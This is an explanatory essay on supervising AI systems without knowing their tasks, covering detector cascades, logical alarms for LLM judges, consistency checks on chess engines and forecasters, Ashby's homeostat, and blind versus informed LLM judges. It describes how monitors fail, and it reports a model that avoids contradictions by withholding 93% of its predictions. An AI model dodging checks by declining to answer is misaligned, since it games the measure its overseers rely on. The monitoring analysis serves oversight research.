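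One way to reduce false alarms could be to run a fast content-blind detector first and give only the sessions it flags to a slower supervisor that knows the task. Suppose that this supervisor dismisses 99% of the 9,999 false alarms and confirms 90% of the 90 real ones. That leaves about 100 false alarms and 81 real ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real, and the supervisor examines about 10,000 sessions instead of a million. In practice the supervisor might do worse, because a session that looks odd to the detector may also look odd to the supervisor.

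This arrangement also misses every fault that the first detector misses. In Agia and colleagues' covering task, either detector could raise the alarm. Requiring both to agree would have cut false alarms from 11% of successful runs to about 3%, but it would have cut the share of failures caught from 88% to about 9%, because the consistency detector rarely reacted when the robot was steadily putting the cover in the wrong place.

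## Can a supervisor find errors when it does not know the right answers?

Unusual behaviour is often harmless, which is why anomaly detectors raise false alarms. A contradiction between two programs is stronger evidence of an error. If one labels an email as spam and the other labels it as not spam, at least one of them is wrong, and a supervisor can know this without reading the email. But the supervisor can't tell which program made the mistake, and if the two agree, they may both be wrong.

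The reasoning is the same for emails, X-rays or loan applications, as long as each question has one right answer.

### An alarm that uses only counts

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) turns this idea into a test. A binary classifier gives each item one of two labels, here *a* or *b*. The supervisor requires every classifier to label correctly more than half of the true *a* items and more than half of the true *b* items. It knows only how many items each classifier labelled *a*. It doesn't have the items or the right answers, and it doesn't know how many items are truly *a*.

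Let Q be the number of items, Qa the number that are truly a, and R the number that one classifier labels a. Some of those R labels are correct, and the rest are mistakes on b items.

- A classifier that meets the requirement correctly labels more than half of the a items, so R > Qa/2. This means that Qa < 2R.
- It can correctly label at most Qa items as a, and it mislabels fewer than half of the Q − Qa items that are truly b. So R < Qa + (Q − Qa)/2, which means that Qa > 2R − Q.

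The classifier can therefore meet the requirement only if:

2R − Q < Qa < 2R

Qa is the same for every classifier, because they all labelled the same items. If no possible value of Qa lies within every classifier's range, at least one classifier is faulty. Here are two examples with 100 items:

| Items labelled a by each classifier | Qa if the first is sound | Qa if the second is sound | Values that suit both |
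|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | More than 80 | Less than 20 | None |
| 60 and 20 | More than 20 | Less than 40 | 21 to 39 |

The alarm goes off in the first example but not in the second. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also use counts of 60 and 20, but they assume that 60 of the items are truly a. The second classifier must then be faulty, because it labelled only 20 items a and cannot have found more than half of the 60. A supervisor with even a rough idea of Qa can catch more faults, and can sometimes tell which classifier is responsible.

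Without that information, the alarm is not very sensitive. If R₁ is the larger count and R₂ the smaller, the two ranges do not overlap when 2R₁ − Q is at least 2R₂, so the counts must differ by about half the number of items. If a classifier tossed a coin for each item and labelled 50 out of 100 as *a*, it would set off the alarm only if the other classifier gave every item the same label.

A stricter requirement makes the alarm more sensitive. If the classifiers must be over 90% correct on each label, the same steps show that the alarm sounds when their counts differ by at least 10 in 100.

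Comparing the labels item by item can also reveal faults that comparing the totals would miss. Suppose two classifiers each label 50 of 100 items a, but never give the same item the same label. Their totals match, so the count test finds no fault. But exactly one of them is right about each item, so they can't both be right about more than half of the items that are really a.

### Three language models grading a fourth

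Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tried the alarm on three language models that graded a fourth model's arithmetic, marking each of 281 answers as right or wrong. Of these answers, 237 were wrong, but the alarm did not use this information.

| Grader | Answers it marked wrong | Number truly wrong if the grader is sound | Wrong answers it caught | Right answers it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | More than 11 | 57% | 77% |
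| Mistral Large | 27 | Less than 54 | 11% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | More than 187 | 89% | 48% |

The ranges for Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo don't overlap, so the alarm sounded for that pair. The counts proved only that at least one had failed the requirement, though in fact both had. Even a supervisor who knew that 237 answers were wrong could not have detected GPT-4 Turbo's failure from its count, because 237 is within GPT-4 Turbo's range. A faulty classifier can make mistakes on both labels that roughly cancel out in the total.

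All three graders marked the same 33 answers as right, and 15 of those were wrong. Nothing in the marks separates these 15 from the other 18. If the graders had made independent mistakes on the wrong answers, all three would have passed only about ten of them, so they seem to have shared some weaknesses.

If three classifiers make independent mistakes, their pattern of agreements and disagreements usually fits only two sets of accuracies, the true one and one in which the labels are swapped and good classifiers look like bad ones. Someone then has to supply information to tell the two apart, such as a reason to believe that most of the classifiers are better than guessing.

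A supervisor can't safely assume that language models make independent mistakes, since they often learn from similar text. The calculation can sometimes show that this assumption is false, for example by giving an accuracy that isn't a real number.

### Who judges the judges?

People often use one language model to judge another's work. A third model could check the judge, but it might need checking too. Minsky met the same problem when he proposed a C-brain to watch the B-brain.

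*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes to ease the problem with arithmetic. A logical alarm cannot evaluate an essay, but a judge that compares two essays may only have to answer "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". The judge is then a classifier with three labels, and a simple program can check its labels against those of other judges. If the alarm sounds, nobody needs another judge to confirm that there is a problem. If it does not sound, the judges may still all be wrong.

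Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of language models' answers with verdicts on which answer is better. One judge is GPT-4 and the other is the combined verdict of MT-Bench's creators. He claims that no possible set of right answers would make both judges more than 50% correct on all three labels, so the alarm should sound.

The paper's own counts contradict this claim. The last column below gives one possible set of right answers.

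| Creators' verdict | GPT-4's verdict | Comparisons | Possible right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
| A | B | 2 | A |
| Tie | A | 1 | A |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| Tie | B | 6 | B in five, tie in one |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |

If these were the right answers, the creators would be correct on five of the six As, ten of the 15 Bs and all four ties. GPT-4 would be correct on four of the As, all of the Bs and three of the ties. Both judges would pass, so the alarm should stay silent. A longer account, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), claims that the alarm would sound for any required accuracy above 46%. This cannot be right either, because the lowest accuracy in the example is 67%.

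GPT-4 does fail when judged against a vote of human experts. The experts found seven ties and GPT-4 declared only three, so it was right about at most three of the seven. But a supervisor with the experts' verdicts would not need a logical alarm. The mistake doesn't affect the reasoning for two labels, but it shows that someone has to check the alarm too.

Even when an alarm is correct, the cause may be that the questions have no definite answers. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of the MT-Bench comparisons, and Corrada-Emmanuel notes that we cannot determine by logic whether the judges or the test is at fault. He also writes that the demonstration "cannot establish the safety and/or validity" of using such alarms to build safer AI.

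### Checking a system against itself

A supervisor with only one system to watch can ask it several related questions and look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed this method for systems whose answers people cannot check, either because the system is better than any human or because nobody knows the answer yet. The method uses inputs whose right answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers are unknown. If the system's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong.

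Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than people do. Leela rates a position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. Few people could say whether a rating of 0.3 is correct, but the rules of chess imply that certain pairs of positions should have the same rating. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change their prospects.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by over 0.05 | Rating changed by over 0.5 |
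|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that let White force checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to zero.

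Making Leela stronger removed contradictions only slowly. When it searched eight times as many positions before giving its rating, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. In the rotation test, a program designed to search for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling. Fluri and colleagues therefore warn that finding no contradictions doesn't mean there are none.

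These checks are less blind than the logical alarm, because someone must know enough about chess to choose the pairs. Rotating a board is a valid test only if there are no pawns, which move in one direction, and no possibility of castling. But a beginner who knows the rules could use the checks to find mistakes made by a program that would easily beat them.

Fluri and colleagues also tested legal decisions. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made each record better or worse, for example by changing the number of previous crimes, and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record. Pentland's auditors could run this test in a sandbox, but it does not show which of the two decisions was wrong.

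Another legal model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. The researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, without changing its meaning. The rewording reversed half of the model's predictions of no violation, but only 7% of its predictions of a violation.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Consistency checks are useful for forecasts because the right answer may not be available for years. Fluri and colleagues used four:

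- **Negation:** the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** rewording a question shouldn't change the answer.
- **Monotonicity:** some quantities can move in only one direction, so the predicted world record for the men's 100 metres cannot be slower in 2040 than in 2036.
- **Bayes' rule:** P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both are the probability that A and B both happen.

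They measured each violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test. The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. So a system that improves on one check may not have become more consistent overall.

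Checks can also raise false alarms if the questions aren't related in the way the supervisor thinks. A program that rewords "before 2035" as "by the end of 2035" has changed the question, and a forecaster may be right to give a different answer. This is a bigger concern when a language model writes the questions, as it did for some of these tests.

### Are inconsistent systems less accurate?

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a supervisor may also want to know whether a system that often contradicts itself is generally less accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models.

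They measured inconsistency by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. At those odds, a 40-cent bet against either party pays a dollar if that party loses. Betting against both costs 80 cents, and at least one must lose, so the bettor makes a profit of at least 20 cents. The actual measure also accounts for prices moving as the bettor trades.

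They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

More inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate, but the strength of the relationship depended on the check. The best check tested whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B). On questions from forecasting websites, violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score, a measure of forecast error. Violations of the negation rule correlated at 0.60 on those questions but at −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

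These correlations compare different forecasters, and a more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues therefore also looked at the models' error rates on a general academic test. Consistency correlated with the Brier score somewhat more strongly than these error rates did. On the two sets of questions, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49 for the betting measure combined across all ten checks, and 0.55 and 0.38 for the test error rates.

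A more useful question for a supervisor is which of one model's answers to distrust. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, examined this with seven recent models. Each problem gave the model some records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and asked for a probability in two ways. For example, a model might say that a source is 70% likely to be careful, and that its latest report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely if it isn't. Together, these answers imply:

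0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

If the model says in a separate conversation that the report is 60% likely to be true, it has contradicted itself.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the two routes. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, equivalent to roughly 7 to 9 points for probabilities near 50%, and these persisted when Potash reworded the questions. GLM 5.3's answers also varied, but mostly at random, so averaging several answers would help, though it would not remove Gemini's persistent inconsistency.

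For every model, direct answers tended to be less accurate when the gap between the two answers was larger, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error for large gaps was 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error for small gaps, although the two most consistent models had only two and four large gaps. Some correlation was inevitable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

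Even so, a supervisor could use the gaps to decide which answers to check first. The simplest tests would not have helped much, because the models passed them almost every time.

### Consistent but wrong

A forecaster can easily be consistent without being accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. A forecaster can also give specific, consistent and wrong answers if they all rest on the same mistake. If it wrongly treats a candidate as having withdrawn, it might give her a 1% chance of winning the election and a 99% chance of not winning.

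A system can also avoid contradictions by not answering. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) compares small language models that could decline to make a prediction. The model with the fewest violations of the rules of probability withheld 93% of its predictions. Another answered much more often and broke those rules in every example it answered. Their accuracy was almost the same (38% and 34%), so a supervisor should count missing answers as well as contradictions.

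A supervisor can also remove a contradiction without correcting the error behind it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't. A supervisor could change both to 50%, but one of the original forecasts may have been right. In Potash's tests, when a model's direct answer was far from the one implied by its other probabilities, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini but tended to be better for Haiku and DeepSeek. So there is no general rule about which answer to trust.

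Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. Training a model for accuracy may improve its consistency more than removing contradictions improves its accuracy. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, although consistency was not an aim.

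*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to correct a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 and searched the news. For each question, the researchers generated related ones, such as the opposite question, and collected the forecaster's probability and reasoning for each.

| Correction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Adjust the probabilities until they fit together | −2.8% |
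| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without special training | +4.0% |
| Average ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% |
| Trained model, without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% |
| Trained model, with the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% |

The first two methods removed every contradiction the researchers measured, but one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The best method removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the check. It required the forecaster's reasoning about each question, whereas finding the contradictions took only the probabilities and the relations between the questions.

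## Can a supervisor correct work when it does not know what the work is for?

A supervisor that cannot supply the right answer can still make a system try something else. In the 1940s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), built the *homeostat*, a machine that corrects itself in this way (Ashby, 1952, *Design for a Brain*).

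The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit produces a current that depends on how far its magnet has turned from the centre, and these currents push the other magnets. Depending on how the units are connected, a nudge to one magnet either soon dies away and all four return to the centre, or it grows until the magnets swing out to the side.

A second feedback loop monitors only whether the magnets stay within a limit of about 45°. If a magnet passes the limit, a switch in that unit moves to the next of 25 positions, which changes the strength and direction of the currents acting on the magnet. Ashby took the values from a table of random numbers, so each new setting is a guess. If the guess fails, the switch moves again every two or three seconds until the magnets stay within the limit.

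In one test, Ashby reversed a connection so that a unit pushed its own magnet away from the centre. The first new setting fixed this. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. The homeostat also reached stable settings after he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built it.

Ashby compares this with an aeroplane's autopilot. If someone connects an ordinary autopilot the wrong way round, it keeps making every roll worse. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but once the plane had tilted too far, it would start changing its own settings until one of them levelled the plane.

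The second loop is a content-blind supervisor. It is simpler than Minsky's B-brain, which chooses a remedy to suit the symptom, because the homeostat responds to only one symptom and has only one remedy. The homeostat also suggests an answer to Minsky's worry that two systems might become unstable if they watch each other too closely. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes Ashby's definition, in which the second loop works intermittently and much more slowly than the first. The first loop therefore has time to settle before the second interferes. The right delay is hard to choose, because the second loop may abandon a setting that was about to work if it acts too soon, and may let a bad one do serious damage if it waits too long.

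### What random retries cost

The homeostat's four switches can be set in 25⁴ = 390,625 ways. In Ashby's simplest recorded examples, which used one or two units, it found a working setting after only one to four changes. Random search is much less practical when good combinations are rare.

Suppose a system has 20 settings, and a random choice for each has a 50% chance of being right. If the supervisor learns only whether all 20 are right, each random try succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰. With a separate signal for each setting, the supervisor can keep the ones that are already right.

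| Signal | How the search works | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole system | Choose all 20 settings again after every failure | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| One for each setting | Get one setting right, then move on to the next | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| One for each setting | Change all the wrong settings at once and keep the right ones | About 6 |

If there are N settings and each has a probability p of being right, getting them all right at once takes 1/pᴺ tries on average, while getting them right one at a time takes N/p. Ashby's own example has 1,000 parts, each with a one-half chance of becoming stable in any second. Waiting for them all to stabilize together would take about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. Stabilizing them in turn would take 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes (the book gives eight minutes, which doesn't match its formula).

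In either case, the supervisor doesn't need to know what any setting does. But someone has to understand the task well enough to divide it into parts and provide a test for each. Programmers do something similar when they write a separate test for each function instead of only testing the whole program.

The figure of 40 also holds only if the right choice for one setting doesn't depend on the others. Ashby points out that in a brain it often does. For example, whether a tongue movement is correct depends on what the teeth are doing. If the settings interact, the supervisor may get one right and then have to change it again.

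A language-model agent is usually more likely than the homeostat to pick an option that works, because it can use information about the task instead of choosing at random.

### Who supplies the limits?

The homeostat doesn't choose its own 45° limit. Ashby says in a later book that before anyone can regulate anything, "we must know what is important and what is wanted" (quoted in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an experimental study of AI judges by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026). Evolution sets an animal's limits, for example by making it feel pain when something damages its body. A designer might give an AI agent a spending cap or a test that the finished program must pass.

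These limits contain some information about the goal. The homeostat's second loop has no information about how the machine works or why a setting failed, but it has a standard for what counts as failure. It is less blind than Minsky's B-brain in that respect.

If the limits are wrong or missing, the supervisor may steer the system towards the wrong goal or fail to act. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. When she was one, doctors set her broken arm without an anaesthetic and she showed no distress. Her mother sometimes smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. The girl was able to move away, but without pain she had no signal to do so.

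Retrying also fails if the first mistake is irreversible. The homeostat changes its settings only after a magnet has crossed the limit, so it cannot protect against an action that does all its damage at once. The cooking game in Yu and colleagues' experiments had the same problem.

### Sensing an error or its cause

A supervisor could avoid some of these problems by detecting the cause of an error before the error happens. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates this with a cow. In the paper, a *regulator* is anything that keeps a system's outcomes under control, such as the parts of a cow's nervous system that keep its blood at a steady temperature.

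A centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat if the blood cools. This is *error-controlled* regulation, because the blood has to cool before the body responds. But when researchers blow icy air past a cow, its blood gets warmer. This is *cause-controlled* regulation, because nerves in the skin sense the cold air and the body responds before the blood cools.

Conant and Ashby argue that error-controlled regulation can never be perfect. If a cow's brain centre kept the blood at exactly the same temperature, the centre would have no error to respond to. A cause-controlled regulator can in principle prevent the error completely, because it gets its information from the disturbance.

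Repetition detectors are error-controlled, because they respond only after the agent has repeated itself. But a supervisor can sometimes detect the cause of an error without knowing the agent's goal. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model often repeated its latest tool call if the record of that call was missing. Whatever the task, a supervisor could check for a missing record and restore it before the agent repeated the call.

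This works because the cause is a fault in the agent's memory. If an agent fixes the wrong bug because it misread the report, a supervisor can find the cause only by comparing the agent's work with the report.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves a narrower result than its title suggests. The title seems to rule out effective supervision by anything that doesn't understand the system it supervises.

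Let S be the states of the system, R the regulator's responses and Z the outcomes. Each combination of a state and a response leads to a definite outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator *optimal* if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which they measure with *entropy*:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If there are only two outcomes and they are equally likely, H is 1. If one of them has a probability of 90%, H falls to about 0.47. If the outcome is always the same, H is 0.

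The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that in some state, a regulator sometimes gives response r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes gives r₂, which leads to a different outcome, z₂.
2. Suppose also that z₁ is at least as common overall as z₂. The regulator could then give r₁ slightly more often in that state, which would make z₁ more common and z₂ less common.
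3. Making the probabilities more unequal lowers H, so the original regulator was not optimal.
4. In an optimal regulator, all the responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The regulator can drop all but one of them without changing H, and this leaves a fixed response to each state.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are a mapping of the system's states. This is a weak sense of the word, because if one response worked in every state, the simplest optimal regulator would always give that response and still count as a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that "model" can be defined in so many ways that someone could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definition.

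According to Kumar and colleagues, the 2025 paper *General Agents Contain World Models* rejects the interpretation in the theorem's title. It argues that the theorem shows only that an agent that minimises entropy responds to each situation in a fixed way. The paper instead proves that an agent able to pursue a wide range of many-step goals must contain an approximate model of its environment.

Low entropy also doesn't mean the outcomes are good. A heater that keeps a bedroom at exactly 40°C produces outcomes with zero entropy. So even an optimal regulator in this sense needs someone to choose which predictable outcome it should produce.

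A more useful lesson for supervision is that if two situations require different responses, the supervisor needs some information that distinguishes them. Kumar and colleagues express this as a condition. Let w and w′ be two possible sets of requirements, and let h(w) be what the supervisor can tell about w. The supervisor has enough information only if:

whenever h(w) = h(w′), every possible piece of work deserves the same verdict under w and w′

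The detector that flagged the repeated directory listings fails this condition because it ignores the user's request. But the condition allows the supervisor to ignore any difference that wouldn't change its verdict.

The homeostat shows that a supervisor without a model can still help. In one experiment, Ashby reversed the connection from one unit to another. The random search ended with the connection running the other way reversed too, which cancelled out the change. If any part of the machine had become a model of its new circumstances, it was the connections between the units. The second loop had only kept changing them until they worked.

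### The metacognitive loop

A random reset can throw away settings that were mostly right. The homeostat loses its adaptation to one environment when it adapts to another, so it has to start again if it returns to the first. The *metacognitive loop*, designed by Michael Anderson, Don Perlis and colleagues, tries to avoid this by diagnosing the problem first. The supervisor notes a departure from expectations, assesses what kind of problem it might be, and guides a response, which might be to ignore the problem, ask for help, make a small adjustment or learn the task again.

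*The Metacognitive Loop I*, a 2006 paper, tested this on programs that learn by trial and error. The programs moved around an 8-by-8 grid that had rewards or penalties in two opposite corners. After 10,000 turns, the researchers changed the rewards. If they swapped a reward with a penalty, a program that had learned well would head straight for the penalty. An ordinary learner gradually adjusts to such a change, but it first has to unlearn what it knew.

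The supervisor compared the program's rewards, and the time between them, with what the program had come to expect. In the simplest version, if those expectations were repeatedly wrong, the program discarded everything it had learned and started again. This was useful after a drastic change, but after a mild one it could erase knowledge that was still mostly correct. A more sophisticated version first estimated how serious the change was, and it performed better overall.

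The supervisor could do this without representing where the reward was or how to reach it. But it received the program's rewards, which directly measured success. A supervisor that sees only an agent's finished work has no such measure.

### Blind and informed judges

Kumar and colleagues tested how much worse a language model judges another model's work when it can't see the source material or instructions behind that work. They call a judge without this information a *blind judge*. An *informed judge* is the same model with the same prompt, but it also sees the missing information.

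In one of their examples, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. The blind judge examined this reply three times and found nothing wrong, while the informed judge caught the mistake.

The researchers had three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) assess 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They scored the judges by *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. A judge that guessed would score 0.5.

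The blind judges, which did not have the document, scored 0.565 to 0.587, and the informed judges scored 0.775 to 0.795. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini but did barely better without the document. A more capable judge might know more facts, but this didn't make up for not having the document.

The gap was sometimes smaller. The material raised Gemini's score only from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't make good use of such long material.

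Blind judges can also flag much correct work. In a test on news summaries, a judge without access to the original article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. When given the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, though it caught slightly fewer errors.

Checking answers for internal contradictions didn't solve the problem either. On another set of answers, adding this check reduced the blind judge's mistaken complaints from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but it also cut the share of errors found from 65% to 30%. The answers were internally consistent even where they contradicted their sources.

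More information helps only if it is relevant. When the researchers gave the judge the source for a different question, its mistaken complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. When they gave it another correct summary of the same news article, it tended to flag accurate sentences that the other summary didn't include, even when it also had the article. A correct answer was more useful for questions with only one right answer.

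When the judge saw only the three sentences most relevant to each claim, which made up about 11% of the source, it found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it saw the whole source. Its mistaken complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. This suggests that an outside firm checking a hospital's AI might not need access to complete patient records, although someone inside the hospital would have to select the relevant parts.

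### When criticism makes the work worse

Kumar and colleagues then put the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a closed loop with the model that had written the response. Two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, had written 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as rules about length or keywords. After one round of revision, the program counted how many requirements the responses met.

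The researchers also tried two alternatives to a judge. In one, they told the model to revise its answer but gave it no criticism. In the other, the checking program reported the real failures. They repeated the experiment with 300 general questions and 300 arithmetic problems, using only the Llama model.

| Feedback | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
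|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Accurate report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instructions, the blind judge's criticism made the responses much worse, while telling the model only to revise made them slightly better. With the judge's criticism, the model fixed 90 unmet requirements but broke 331 that it had previously met. When told only to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly criticised 185 of the 331, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of changes the model made elsewhere.

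The model still had the original instructions when it revised, which probably explains the difference. It can find some of its own mistakes by comparing its answer with the instructions when someone tells it to look again, but if someone tells it that a particular paragraph is wrong, it may change it even though nothing was wrong. A supervisor that doesn't know the requirements can therefore do more harm by giving specific advice than by giving none.

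Further rounds made the damage worse. In a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round of the blind judge's criticism, 71% after two and 68% after three. Three rounds of simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 90%. Passing on only the blind judge's most serious complaint reduced the harm from a single round by about 60%, but the responses still ended up worse than before.

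Asking for another try doesn't always help, though. On arithmetic problems it was the most harmful kind of feedback, and the model made 69 of its 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check whether it has followed it, but has nothing similar to consult when it reconsiders a finished calculation. Telling it to revise may then lead it to change a correct answer.

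The checking program avoided this because it asked for revision only when an answer was wrong. On the general questions and arithmetic, it didn't identify the mistake, but it still raised the scores from 77% to 81% and from 88% to 91%, and no correct answer became wrong. Like the homeostat's second loop, the program signalled failure and left the system to find something better. But it could recognise failure only because it had the right answers, which a content-blind supervisor wouldn't have.

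In the instruction-following experiment, the blind judge saw neither the requirements nor the user's request, so it had very little basis for judging the response. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried a more realistic version in which the judge saw the request without the requirements. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points, and the model broke 66 requirements while fixing 28. On the general questions, the blind judge saw the question and lacked only the source material. The score fell by 4 points, but this drop was not clearly different from the effect of telling the model to revise.

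The choice of judge also matters. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, using the same 300-response subset for the instructions.

| Task | Change after blind Haiku's report | Change after informed Haiku's report |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −9.2 points | +7.1 points |
| General questions | −7.3 points | +15.7 points |
| Arithmetic | −3.7 points | +5.7 points |

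Haiku's informed criticism was much more useful than Gemini's on the last two tasks, while blind criticism lowered the scores with both judges. The decline on arithmetic was small enough that it could be due to chance with either judge. Judges therefore seem to need information about the task to criticise well, but having it doesn't guarantee that they will use it well.

The study is a preprint from a company, Hosho, and has other limits. Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions, many based on Ashby's theory. They tested 81, and only 32 met the standard they had set, although 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm when they made them. The models that revised their work were also small, and more capable ones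 might be better at rejecting bad advice.

The results still give some support to the vague message in Fan and colleagues' harness, which doesn't specify what is wrong with the agent's code. By the time the harness sends it, the agent probably loses little by trying something else.

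## Can one system assist another without working out its goals?

Kumar and colleagues found that criticism from a judge that didn't know the requirements could make a model's work worse. An assistant can also help without giving advice, by making more things possible for whoever it is helping. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in *Empowerment* (2013) that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

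### Measuring what an agent can do

*Empowerment* is a measure of how many different future states an agent can reliably bring about by its own actions. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. They defined it as the *channel capacity* between an agent's actions and what it senses afterwards. Channel capacity is a term from communications engineering for the most information that a channel can reliably carry:

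E = max [H(S) − H(S given A)]

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions, S is the state that follows, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, even if it never does it.

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to one state, so the second term is zero. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

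Suppose an agent in a long corridor can move one cell left or right, or stay put. In two steps it can reach five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If there is a locked door directly to its left, it can reach only three cells, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An assistant that unlocks the door adds 0.74 bits without needing to know which way the agent wants to go.

The word "reliably" matters when outcomes are partly random. A lift that can take someone to any of four floors gives them 2 bits of empowerment if the buttons work. If it goes to a random floor whatever they press, their empowerment is zero, even though they may still end up on any floor.

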